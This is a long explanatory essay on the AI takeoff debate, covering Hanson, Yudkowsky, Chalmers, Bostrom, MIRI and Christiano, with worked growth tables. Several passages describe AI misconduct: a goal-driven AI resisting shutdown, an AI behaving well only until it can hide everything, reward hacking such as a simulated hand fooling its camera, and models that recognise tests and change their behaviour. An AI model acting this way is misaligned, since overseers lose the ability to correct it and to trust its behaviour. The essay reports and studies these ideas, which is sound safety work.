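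Hanson's list is useful, though some items matter less than he suggested. An AI doesn't have to come from a small project to be dangerous, and a large company with a modest lead might also get far ahead of its rivals. He also argued that chatbots were especially unlike the systems people feared, because they did not improve themselves or act as agents. That was reasonable in March 2023, but companies have since turned the same kind of model into agents that write software and help with AI research.

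### The predictions in 2026

| Question | Hanson | Yudkowsky | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which route comes first? | Emulated brains | AI that programmers design and write | Neural networks that developers train |
| What does ability depend on? | Many small insights and a lot of detailed knowledge | Mainly a good basic design | A fairly simple design, vast amounts of human writing and many small refinements |
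| How far ahead is the leader? | Probably a year at most, in the case of emulations | Possibly far enough to overtake the world | Several companies have comparable models |
| Do ideas spread? | Yes, through leaks, trade and shared standards | Less, because AI designs differ too much | Yes, and most leading models use similar designs |
| Do projects need suppliers? | Yes | Less and less as technology advances | Yes, for chips, electricity and a great deal of capital |

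Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky predicted that AI would advance through trained neural networks. This mistake weakened Yudkowsky's argument more than Hanson's, because Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that could improve itself by reading and editing its own code. An AI can't easily improve a trained network that way.

Yudkowsky was closer to right about what an AI's ability depends on. Hanson had found plausible Lenat's theory that AI now needed people to collect knowledge in small pieces, and he had accepted most older researchers' view that success was many decades away. Instead, one general method of training produced models that can translate, write programs and prove theorems. But language models, unlike AlphaGo Zero, got much of their ability from text people had written. Hanson was right that accumulated human knowledge would be valuable, even though no one had to enter it by hand.

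Hanson's best predictions were about the structure of the industry. His story about emulations fits today's AI companies very well, with their large investments, close competitors, steady leaks and early sales. None of them resembles UberTool, which was going to keep its best tools to itself. Governments and competitors have also watched the leading AI improve for years, so it doesn't look like a brain in a basement that could go from powerless to all-powerful without warning.

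It is too early to judge Hanson's forecast of a new growth mode. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports predictions that AI will add between 0.1% and 30% to annual growth over the next decade. Even at 30% a year, the economy would take more than two and a half years to double, while Hanson eventually expects it to double in months.

No foom has happened either. That counts only slightly against Yudkowsky, because he expected the sharpest acceleration after AIs could do AI research themselves, and they have only recently begun to do a substantial share of it. Close competition between companies doesn't settle the debate, because the importance of a lead depends on how fast AI is improving. A company three months behind is a serious rival if AI doubles in ability once a year. If it doubled every week, the leader would be thirteen doublings ahead,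 or about eight thousand times as capable.

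## Bostrom's Superintelligence and the academic version of the argument

For decades, hardly any academics took up Good's argument. People discussed it on mailing lists, on blogs and at the Singularity Institute's events. Chalmers, who had first come across the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997, spoke at the institute's Singularity Summit in New York in 2009 and turned the talk into a paper for a philosophy journal. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) sets out the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

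### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which is at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
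4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each line also includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to create them.

This is a much milder claim than the one Yudkowsky had made in the 1990s. Chalmers thought the later steps might well take only years, but his argument would succeed even with a soft takeoff, in which they took several decades. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years.

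He gives two reasons for the first premise. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. The second premise depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Programming and machine learning are probably extendible, but ordinary reproduction is not, because getting better at it does not produce more intelligent children.

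The third premise is Good's loop. Suppose the first AI+ is more intelligent than its creator, and every machine in the series can build a successor that exceeds it by at least the same margin. Enough rounds then lead to superintelligence. This requires the proportionality thesis, the premise missing from Good's paragraph, which Chalmers considered the argument's most crucial assumption. He supported it by pointing out that small differences between people can have large effects on what they design. Turing, for example, helped invent the computer, while an average person would have invented nothing important. This is some evidence that design ability rises steeply with intelligence among humans, but it doesn't show how much harder it would be to design something more intelligent than Turing.

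At one of Chalmers's talks, in Berkeley, a teacher parodied Good's argument. If a superteacher is someone who teaches better than any existing teacher, and training teachers is a kind of teaching, then a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, presumably because a pupil's brain limits what even the best teacher can achieve. Chalmers agreed that the comparison deserved thought but replied that designing AI may not have such a limit. The parody shows that an argument of Good's form proves nothing without the proportionality thesis.

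### What could prevent an explosion

Chalmers sorted the possible obstacles into three groups:

- **Structural obstacles.** Humans may already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or unable to build anything cleverer than themselves, or the gains may shrink from one generation to the next.
- **Correlation obstacles.** The ability that feeds on itself may not bring other abilities with it. Machines might become vastly better at programming without getting much better at science or at making peace.
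- **Manifestation obstacles.** Disasters, shortages or a lack of will may stop people or machines from building what they could build.

He thought a lack of will was the most likely defeater. But when he discussed this at West Point, the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not try to prevent such machines, because a foreign power might then build them first.

Seed AI plays only a small part in this version. Chalmers noted that the loop could in principle start with a system well below human level, as long as that system could improve itself. But humans were the clearest example he knew of a system that can design intelligence, and he found it far from obvious that anything less intelligent could.

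The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published 26 responses. In a reply also called *The Singularity*, Chalmers counted about four authors who thought a singularity likely, eleven who were sympathetic, three who were mildly sceptical and seven who rejected the idea. He was a little disappointed that none of them had focused on the proportionality thesis. The argument was now respectable enough to debate in a journal, but this thesis, its weakest step, had no more support than in 1965.

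### Bostrom's account of takeoff

Bostrom was running the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford when he published *Superintelligence* in 2014. In the book he kept the term "seed AI" and asked how people could set the initial conditions so as to survive an intelligence explosion. He measured a takeoff from the point where a machine matches one human to the point where it vastly exceeds the combined intelligence of humanity.

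| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do | Projects taking off at the same time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Test different approaches, train experts, negotiate treaties | Very likely several |
| Moderate | Months or years | Use existing institutions, but not develop new ones | One or several |
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Carry out plans made beforehand | Almost certainly one |

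Bostrom conceded that nothing like a fast or moderate takeoff had ever happened outside myth and religion. He still thought a slow one improbable, though he did not rule it out. To explain why, he proposed a rule:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom gave no units for either and called the rule qualitative. The rule is close to a definition, since anyone who knows the effort and the result can calculate the recalcitrance. The argument depends on how the two quantities would change during a takeoff.

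Bostrom expected optimisation power, the effort applied to improving the system, to rise. A machine that matched a human would attract money and researchers. Later it might reach what he called the crossover, the point where the system does most of the work of improving itself. After that, every gain in its ability would add to the effort to improve it further.

He also thought recalcitrance might fall at about human level. If programmers had been missing a single key insight, finding it might take the AI from below human level to far above it. A project could also buy more computers. A machine that understood text as well as a ten-year-old but read at a computer's speed could master the Library of Congress within a few weeks.

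The library example now looks less plausible. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* (Grace, 2014), a reading guide to the chapter, asked why such a machine wouldn't already have read most of the Internet while learning to read. This is roughly what happened with language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text, using huge numbers of chips, long before the models match people at most tasks. The easy gains from reading and buying hardware therefore come mostly before human level, which makes a sudden jump at that point less likely.

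Grace also doubted that a project would reach the crossover soon. If Google made its search engine 10% faster and its staff spent 0.5% of their working time searching, they would save 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement would arrive only 1.0005 times as fast. To get strong feedback, Google would have to produce most of what its own staff depend on.

### The formula with numbers

Suppose a system starts with an ability of 1 and contributes effort equal to its ability in each round of research. Outside researchers contribute 9 units a round, so at first the system does a tenth of the work. Recalcitrance starts at 10, so ten units of effort raise the system's ability by one point.

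If recalcitrance stays at 10, the system gains 1 point in the first round, 1.1 in the second and 1.21 in the third, with each gain 10% larger than the one before. If every point gained instead makes further improvement one unit harder, recalcitrance rises from 10 to 11 to 12, as fast as the total effort, and the system gains 1 point in every round.

| Rounds completed | Ability (constant recalcitrance) | System's share of the work | Ability (rising recalcitrance) | System's share of the work |
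|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 17 | 65% | 11 | 55% |
| 20 | 58 | 87% | 21 | 70% |
| 30 | 165 | 95% | 31 | 78% |
| 40 | 444 | 98% | 41 | 82% |

The system passes the crossover in both cases, after seven rounds in one and nine in the other, but it grows exponentially only when recalcitrance is constant. When recalcitrance rises, the system ends up doing four fifths of the work but improves no faster than it did at the start, so reaching the crossover is not enough for an explosion.

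Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, made the same point algebraically. If effort and recalcitrance both rise in proportion to intelligence, growth is steady instead of explosive. He also wrongly claimed that Bostrom never mentions rising recalcitrance. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff remained possible if the rise was slight.

The table also leaves out how long a round lasts. The system with constant recalcitrance takes forty years to reach 444 if each round lasts a year, which is a slow takeoff, but only forty days if each round lasts a day.

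In Bostrom's own example, recalcitrance falls. He supposed that a constant amount of outside effort doubles a system's capacity every eighteen months, roughly in line with past progress in hardware and software. This requires recalcitrance to halve whenever capacity doubles. At the crossover, the system's own effort also starts to matter. The next doubling then takes seven and a half months, capacity grows a thousandfold in just under eighteen months, and at eighteen months the formula gives infinite capacity. Bostrom offered this only as an illustration and expected physical limits to prevent infinite growth.

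Bostrom's result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that a round of improvement can become arbitrarily short. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth cannot reach infinity in a finite time unless the length of a round shrinks towards zero. If a new model always takes at least a month to train, at most eighteen rounds fit into eighteen months, and each produces a finite gain. Growth could still be extremely fast, but the curve would not become vertical as Bostrom's does.

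The other assumption is that doubling capacity doubles the research. The eighteen-month figure comes from trends in computing, and doubling a computer's power doesn't necessarily make its ideas twice as good. Past research effort grew too, as Thorstad's figures on chip research show, but far less than capacity did.

### From a fast takeoff to the control problem

Much of the rest of the book depends on how far ahead one project could get. Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. A project with one could suppress competitors and form a "singleton", a world with a single decision-making body at the top.

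To estimate typical leads, Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union competed to develop, including the atomic bomb, satellites and long-range missiles. The second country lagged by about 1, 4, 4, 36, 49 and 60 months. Even with the shortest of these lags, a takeoff lasting a few days would be over before the second project's takeoff began.

A moderate takeoff could have the same result if most of the acceleration comes late. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. Its nearest rival is six months behind, so it doesn't reach the crossover until month fifteen, three months after the leader has finished.

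His argument for solving the control problem in advance then goes as follows:

1. The takeoff is short, or speeds up late, so one project gets far ahead.
2. That project's AI gains a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The AI's goals therefore determine what happens to everyone.
4. An AI does not have good goals unless its makers take great care to give it some.
5. Once the AI has the advantage, nobody can correct its goals.
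6. So its makers have to solve the problem before the takeoff starts.

Hanson objected to the first step, as he had in 2008. In a review quoted in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), he wrote that intelligence is a name for being good at many mental tasks, so "there's no one place to improve it" and no obvious way for one project to outpace the world. Bostrom replied, in part, that companies leak secrets because people change jobs or take bribes, whereas an AI has no disgruntled employees. That may be true once an AI runs its own project, but human employees would run it until shortly before then, and rivals could learn from them throughout that time.

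### What survives if the takeoff is slow

The fourth step rests on the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis, neither of which concerns speed. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Brundage's example is a being as clever as Einstein who wants only to count the blades of grass in a yard. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals would share some subgoals. They would try to stay in existence, keep their goals unchanged, become more intelligent, improve their technology and acquire resources, because these all help achieve almost any final goal.

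Together the two theses explain how an AI could be dangerous without any malice. In an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, an AI told to keep people safe and happy might seal everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips. In 1998 Bostrom thought an AI would have unintended goals only if somebody made a serious mistake, but by 2014 he thought people should expect such mistakes by default.

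An AI that took thirty years to become superintelligent could also have bad goals. But a slow takeoff would give people time to notice them and several competing systems to compare, so they would not have to get everything right on the first attempt. It would also make early research less valuable, because, as Bostrom wrote, most preparations made beforehand would become obsolete as better solutions came into view. A reader can therefore accept both theses and still doubt that anyone needed to work on the control problem in 2014, which is close to what Karnofsky had argued two years earlier. Brundage disagreed because he thought Bostrom's account of how goals go wrong would help people design much weaker systems, even if superintelligence never appeared.

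Instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to improve itself, but it doesn't show that the AI could do so quickly. As Benthall pointed out, that depends on recalcitrance.

### Whether anyone could see or measure it

Marcus Hutter, an AI theorist, was one of the few who fully agreed with Chalmers that a singularity was likely. He was less sure what it would mean for intelligence to explode. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) imagined a society of minds running on computers that keep getting faster. If the minds and their virtual surroundings speed up equally, the only change the inhabitants notice is that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside soon find the activity too fast to follow. They might not even recognise it as intelligent, since perfectly compressed information looks like random noise.

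Chalmers thought both groups would notice more than this. The insiders would probably have some unaccelerated process to compare themselves with, and better algorithms would change how they think as well as how fast. Hutter's puzzle is about what the two groups would experience, and it offers little comfort to the people outside. He also described an "outward" explosion, in which the machines turn more and more matter into computers and the humans can only flee.

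Hutter also raised the possibility that intelligence has an upper limit. He and Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, had defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments and scored it from zero to one. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score. Chess has a similar limit, because nobody can play better than perfectly. If a chess program's skill rises steadily from 0 towards a perfect 1, measuring it as 1/(1 − skill) makes the same progress shoot up to infinity.

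Toby Walsh (2016), an AI researcher in Sydney, used the choice of scale against the singularity in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, noting that exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Chalmers had foreseen this objection and required a scale that fits people's ordinary sense of what counts as much more intelligent. No one has agreed on such a scale, but the choice hardly matters, because it doesn't change whether a machine can cure diseases or seize power by a given date.

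### Diminishing returns and self-improvement

Walsh expected machines to surpass people within thirty or forty years, but he doubted there would be runaway growth in their intelligence. He argued that most AI systems improve quickly at first and then meet diminishing returns, so even endless self-improvement might produce only a limited gain.

He thought one of the strongest objections was that being good at a task differs from being good at improving how one learns tasks. Deep learning had greatly improved speech recognition, but a network that recognises speech does nothing to improve deep learning, so people had to do that. Humans also find it much easier to learn a new skill than to become better at learning in general.

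This is a good objection to the idea that any capable AI will improve itself. It applies less to an AI whose task is AI research, and such systems now exist. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists cases in which AI has found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, helped write the code for new AI systems, and run experiments to improve them. The paper calls these minor examples of automating the work. They show that AI can help improve AI, but not that the returns are high enough for an intelligence explosion.

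Benthall tried to settle the question of returns for one ability, prediction. A system that learns from evidence can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately or faster, starting from better assumptions, or getting better data. Its calculations can't be better than exact, their speed depends on the hardware, and it has no evidence with which to choose better starting assumptions. That leaves data, which it has to collect from the world. Benthall concluded that an AI can't get far by rewriting its own code alone. But today's software may be far from the limits he described, and an AI could also buy chips and gather data, as AI companies do. His argument is strongest against a program that takes off alone on one computer, as Yudkowsky had imagined Elisson doing.

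J. Storrs Hall, an engineer who wrote about nanotechnology and AI, had criticised the same scenario in 2008. He thought stories of a hard takeoff were circular, because the AI in them started with the superhuman abilities that the process was supposed to produce. He argued that a young AI that tried to improve its own hardware, software and factories would be competing with the whole world's industry in every field at once. It would do better to specialise in whatever it did best and buy the rest. This is Hanson's argument about trade from the AI's point of view, and it is open to the same reply, that copies of one AI could divide the work among themselves.

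### Goertzel's criticism from inside the movement

Goertzel had been trying to build superintelligence for years. In 2015 he reviewed Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments that it could cause extinction. He found some logic in them but thought the two men exaggerated the danger. He wrote that their formal arguments show that a terrible outcome is possible, but that people then talk informally as if it were likely. He also thought the arguments applied mainly to machines that maximise a reward, which is only one way to design an AI. He preferred to think of intelligence as an open-ended process with no fixed goal.

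Bostrom was right about orthogonality, which is only the claim that a clever machine *could* have almost any goal. Estimating how likely a dangerous goal is requires studying how developers choose and train goals, and in 2014 there was little to study. But a disaster doesn't have to be likely to deserve attention. Chalmers had already argued that even a 1% chance of a singularity within a century would justify having a hundred people think hard about it.

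Goertzel took the danger seriously enough to propose an "AI Nanny", a machine somewhat more intelligent than humans that would stop anyone from building a more powerful one until people understood the risks. Chalmers worried that a nanny would be harder to build than an ordinary AI of equal ability, so by the time one was ready, somebody would probably have an ordinary AI one level above it.

### Famous readers

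The book found readers far beyond philosophy, including Bill Gates and Elon Musk, who both recommended it. In December 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race, since it would "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate". Walsh quotes this and adds that Gates, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak issued similar warnings. A year later The New Yorker profiled Bostrom in Khatchadourian's *The Doomsday Invention*, with a subtitle about whether AI would bring "utopia or destruction".

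Hawking's sentence repeats Good's argument about self-improving machines but omits its conditions. Newspaper critics often responded to this shortened version by pointing out how limited existing AI was. Brundage complained that they missed Bostrom's point. Bostrom accepted that superintelligence might be decades away, but argued that the control problem was hard enough that work on it needed to start early.

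Endorsements from famous people brought in money, though they don't make the argument stronger. Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research, of which $1.5 million went to a centre led by Bostrom.

### MIRI's mathematics of successors

During these years MIRI worked on how a system that redesigns itself can be sure its successor will have the same goals, a problem seed AI had raised from the beginning. In 2013 Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff studied a simplified case in which an agent takes an action only if it can prove the action is safe. The agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule and reasons from the same axioms.

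The agent doesn't know what its successor will do, so it can't check each action in advance. It needs a general guarantee that any action the successor proves safe is safe. Since both use the same axioms, the agent would have to prove that its own proofs are reliable. A theorem published by the logician Martin Löb in 1955 rules this out. It shows that a consistent system of this kind can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, it is true" only for statements that the system can already prove. The agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms, which could approve a weaker one still, but a self-improving AI is supposed to become a better reasoner with each step.

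MIRI's researchers found partial ways around the obstacle. They took it as a sign that nobody yet understood how an ideal agent should reason about minds like its own. They did not think a real AI would refuse to build anything because it lacked a proof, since people trust one another without one. Their later work on logical induction was part of the same research agenda.

Another line of work started from instrumental convergence. An AI with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal afterwards. In a 2015 paper, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong called an AI "corrigible" if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it, and they tried to write down goals for an AI with a shutdown button. An AI that scores less when someone presses the button will try to prevent that, while one that scores more will try to get the button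 pressed. Armstrong proposed adjusting the scores so that the AI is indifferent to whether the button is pressed. But an indifferent AI also has no reason to keep the button working, or to give one to its successors.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues did not find a complete solution. In 2001 he had hoped that an AI uncertain about its own goals would welcome correction, but fourteen years later they could not specify even a reliable off switch. Unlike the theorem about successors, this difficulty doesn't depend on self-improvement. It can arise in any AI that plans ahead and understands that someone might turn it off, even if it gained those abilities slowly.

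## The case for gradual takeoff and the change in safety research

During the 2010s, many AI safety researchers gave up the idea of a sudden takeoff but still feared that advanced AI would end in disaster. Paul Christiano, then working on alignment at OpenAI, made the best-known case for this view in his February 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*.

### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's argument has two premises:

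1. Before anyone can build an extremely powerful AI, somebody can build a slightly worse one, because that is easier.
2. The slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect on the world.

If both claims are true, weaker AIs will already have transformed the economy by the time anyone can build one capable of taking over the world. Christiano expected investors to fund the weaker AIs first. If a company could raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, he reasoned, then somebody could have profited six months earlier by spending half as much on one that only transformed it.

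A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense brings large changes sooner, because rapid growth starts before the decisive system exists. He made this testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 24 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19% a year.

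Research should speed up in the same visible way. Suppose human researchers contribute one unit of progress a year, and AIs contribute an amount that doubles every year.

| Year | Humans | AIs | Total | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 1.125 | |
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 11% |
| 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50% |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 67% |

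The AIs contribute as much as human researchers in year 4, but by then research has been speeding up for some time. The table depends on Christiano's guess that AI would take roughly a year to become twice as useful at that point. If the AIs' contribution doubled every week instead, they would get from the first row to the last in five weeks.

Christiano thought the best argument against gradual takeoff was the gap between humans and chimpanzees, which Yudkowsky had used in 2008. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to invent things, while developers try to make every version of an AI as useful as they can. An AI at the chimpanzee stage would therefore be much more useful than a chimpanzee. He likewise expected AIs that are mediocre at self-improvement to come before AIs that are great at it. He accepted that nuclear weapons were a big exception to this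 pattern. Scott Alexander writes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

### How often technology jumps

Christiano said his basic argument had a great historical record. The research group AI Impacts had been collecting evidence on this for years. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, extended until 2020) looked for inventions that had leapt ahead of the previous trend. The researchers chose a measure for each invention, worked out its past rate of progress, and counted how many years early the new result came. In their example, a quantity that normally rises by two units a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. That is a hundred years of progress in five, so the result came 95 years early.

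AI Impacts examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps worth ten or more years of progress at the earlier rate. It classed 39 of them as large, meaning worth at least a hundred years. Of those, 14 were also robust, meaning the earlier trend was clear enough for the break to be obvious. These 14 jumps came from ten events, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first transatlantic telegraph cable and the first nuclear weapons, and appeared in 12 of the 38 trends.

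These figures are too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, an outside check on 50 technologies, estimates that roughly four had jumps. Grace (2020) concluded in *Discontinuous progress in history* that large jumps were more common than she had previously thought, "though still not that common".

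The causes of the jumps are more useful for thinking about AI than the totals. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, by weight, to twice as powerful. In 1945, nuclear weapons reached about 4,500 times the power of TNT, because physicists had found a new source of energy whose release depends on a threshold.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the quickest liner. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for sixteen years, but this had no effect on the record for crossing the Atlantic until one could fly far enough. AI could jump in the same way if a system got steadily better at research but was of little use on its own until it became reliable enough to finish a whole project.

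Other findings favour Christiano. Trends in product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other trends. Such features are often not what buyers care about most. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, ran at a loss for years. AI companies compete on how useful their systems are, which is the sort of measure Christiano expected to improve smoothly. AI Impacts also examined two AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, and found no jump of even ten years' progress in either, although the image data covered only two years.

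### Drexler's services

Eric Drexler, whose ideas for confining superhuman machines Vinge had rejected in 1993, questioned whether there would be a seed AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, he proposed a model he called comprehensive AI services.

Drexler started from the way people develop AI, which involves many tasks, such as proposing designs, writing code, running experiments and checking results. Developers can automate these one at a time, using separate systems that each do a limited job and then stop. As they automate more of the work, AI improves faster, which helps them automate the rest. Eventually there are AI services for every task people want done, including creating new services. The self-improvement happens across a whole industry, and no single program has to rewrite itself or have its own long-term goals.

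Drexler did not claim that this would be slow. He argued that people could use superintelligent abilities without building a superintelligent agent, and could use some systems to check others. This is Karnofsky's "tool" on a much larger scale, and many customers again prefer agents. Companies have also found that one general model can do thousands of tasks. Drexler was more accurate about research, where AI has taken over one task after another while people carry on with the rest.

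### The 2021 exchanges

In the autumn of 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about takeoff on Discord. Carl Shulman and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, joined for part of the discussion, and the participants published the logs. Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff Speeds* heading by heading. He agreed that a slightly worse version nearly always comes first, but thought people could learn very little from this.

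One of his three main reasons was that a technology can be nearly complete and still have little of its eventual effect. An hour before Fermi's pile started its chain reaction, it was only slightly worse, yet it produced hardly any power. Similarly, nobody had launched a currency a year before Bitcoin that had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

Another was that regulation and bureaucracy keep new technology out of the economy. AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but companies would still wait years for permission to sell it. Yudkowsky therefore expected economic output to grow by about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone, in which case Christiano's economic test would fail.

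The third reason matters most for safety. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does will behave well, because its operators would otherwise catch it. Once it can hide everything, it no longer has that reason to behave, so its conduct changes suddenly even if its ability to deceive has grown smoothly.

Christiano replied that new inventions usually start out weak. Cotra illustrated their disagreement with the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. Yudkowsky thought AI's equivalent was still to come and might change everything at once. Christiano thought it had already arrived, in early neural networks that impressed researchers but had little other effect, and that AI was now in a long period of investment like the one that turned aeroplanes into an industry. He also argued that if some prototype could improve itself to superintelligence in a day, a system from years earlier could have done it in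 a month, and so would have taken off first. This argument requires the ability to self-improve to develop smoothly, which Yudkowsky denied it would.

Shulman added that a huge leap in AI design is unlikely to coincide with the moment when AIs start to speed up their own development. People who expect a sudden takeoff still hope or fear that someone will discover a far more powerful kind of AI. *Foom and Doom 1: Brain in a Box in a Basement*, a later essay defending this idea, responds to the objection that someone would have found it already. It concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. Its examples of such late breakthroughs are wheeled suitcases and a new shape of baseball bat, but neither had anything like AI's research budget.

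### Trying to bet

Christiano was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept citing events such as AlphaGo as surprises for the other side. He offered to bet on anything Yudkowsky chose to do with AI, science or technology.

Christiano and Yudkowsky found it very hard to find a bet. Both expected existing trends to continue for the next few years, so their short-term forecasts were similar. They disagreed about what would happen at the end, when money would be no use to the winner. They also cared about different things. Christiano had views on revenue, investment and chip makers, while Yudkowsky was interested in what a prototype might be able to do before anyone sold it.

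Each also misjudged what the other believed. Yudkowsky listed events that he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own, including ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year and a single AI costing $10 trillion to train. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers, and thought the dangers of AI would become acute before anyone spent that much.

Christiano predicted that Nvidia would lose its huge mark-up on AI chips and that its shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI. Instead, Nvidia became the most valuable company in the world. He also expected spending on AI to reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year, or even trillions, before superintelligence arrived, which Yudkowsky found hard to reconcile with his own model. Technology companies now spend hundreds of billions a year on data centres, so Christiano's spending forecast has been more accurate.

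They finally found a disagreement over the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano put the chance of an AI winning gold by 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. No money was at stake. Since 16% is twice 8%, a gold would earn Yudkowsky one "bit" of credit, which in principle doubles the weight given to his views relative to Christiano's. If no AI won gold, Christiano would earn only about an eighth of a bit, because he had given that outcome a 92% chance and Yudkowsky had given it 84%.

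In July 2025 AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold standard, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet. He had written in advance that losing might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. But he had also said he would change his mind less if AI won in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problem. Both systems failed on the sixth and last problem. An AI had reached the silver standard the year before, so the gold followed earlier progress. The bet shows that Christiano underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. As he had warned, it is weak evidence about sudden jumps, because companies had spent so little on the problem before then.

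### Learning from present systems

The dispute affects what safety researchers should do. If Christiano is right, they can experiment on weaker systems and learn from what goes wrong. If the dangerous system arrives suddenly or works differently from weaker ones, its makers get one attempt and can prepare for it only through theory, as MIRI did in its work on successors.

The move towards experiments began before Christiano's essay. In June 2016 he and five other researchers, including Amodei and Olah, published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. All four of the advisers who helped Open Philanthropy judge MIRI's research that year were among the six. They mentioned the fear of superintelligence, but thought people could discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios. They described five problems that researchers could study in the systems of the day, using an office cleaning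 robot as the example:

- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up.
- **Oversight.** It has to learn to throw away sweet wrappers but keep mobile phones, without asking its owner about every object.
- **Safe exploration.** It should try out new ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
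- **Unfamiliar surroundings.** Habits it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

A robot of this kind can hack its reward without redesigning itself or outwitting anyone. Reward hacking is a small version of the heroin drips and concrete coffins that worried Bostrom's colleague Armstrong, because in both cases the machine does what its goal literally requires.

A year later, Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tried a remedy. They trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in a formula. A person compared pairs of short video clips and chose the better one in each. A neural network learned to predict those choices, and the robot learned to move in ways the network scored highly. The training took about 900 comparisons.

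The method also failed in one task, where a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be holding it. This toy problem showed that an AI trained for human approval may learn to fool the human. Companies later used the same basic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to turn language models into chatbots, so this safety research also made AI much easier to sell.

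But experiments on present models help only if the models behave the same way outside tests. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's more recent warning that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and are already adjusting their behaviour. This is similar to Yudkowsky's point about concealment. Researchers might see AIs' behaviour improve gradually over years mainly because the AIs have become better at recognising tests.

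### Gradual does not mean slow

"Gradual" means that ability rises without a jump, but the rise can still be steep. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compares this to Mount Everest, which is steep even though every spot is only slightly higher than the ground a millimetre away.

He was discussing a model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of all human jobs, weighted by their economic value, to 100%, and that AIs far better than people would follow within another year. He gave about a 25% chance that the first stage would take less than a year, and a 10% chance that it would take less than three months. He expected rapid progress partly because AI would automate AI research before most other work.

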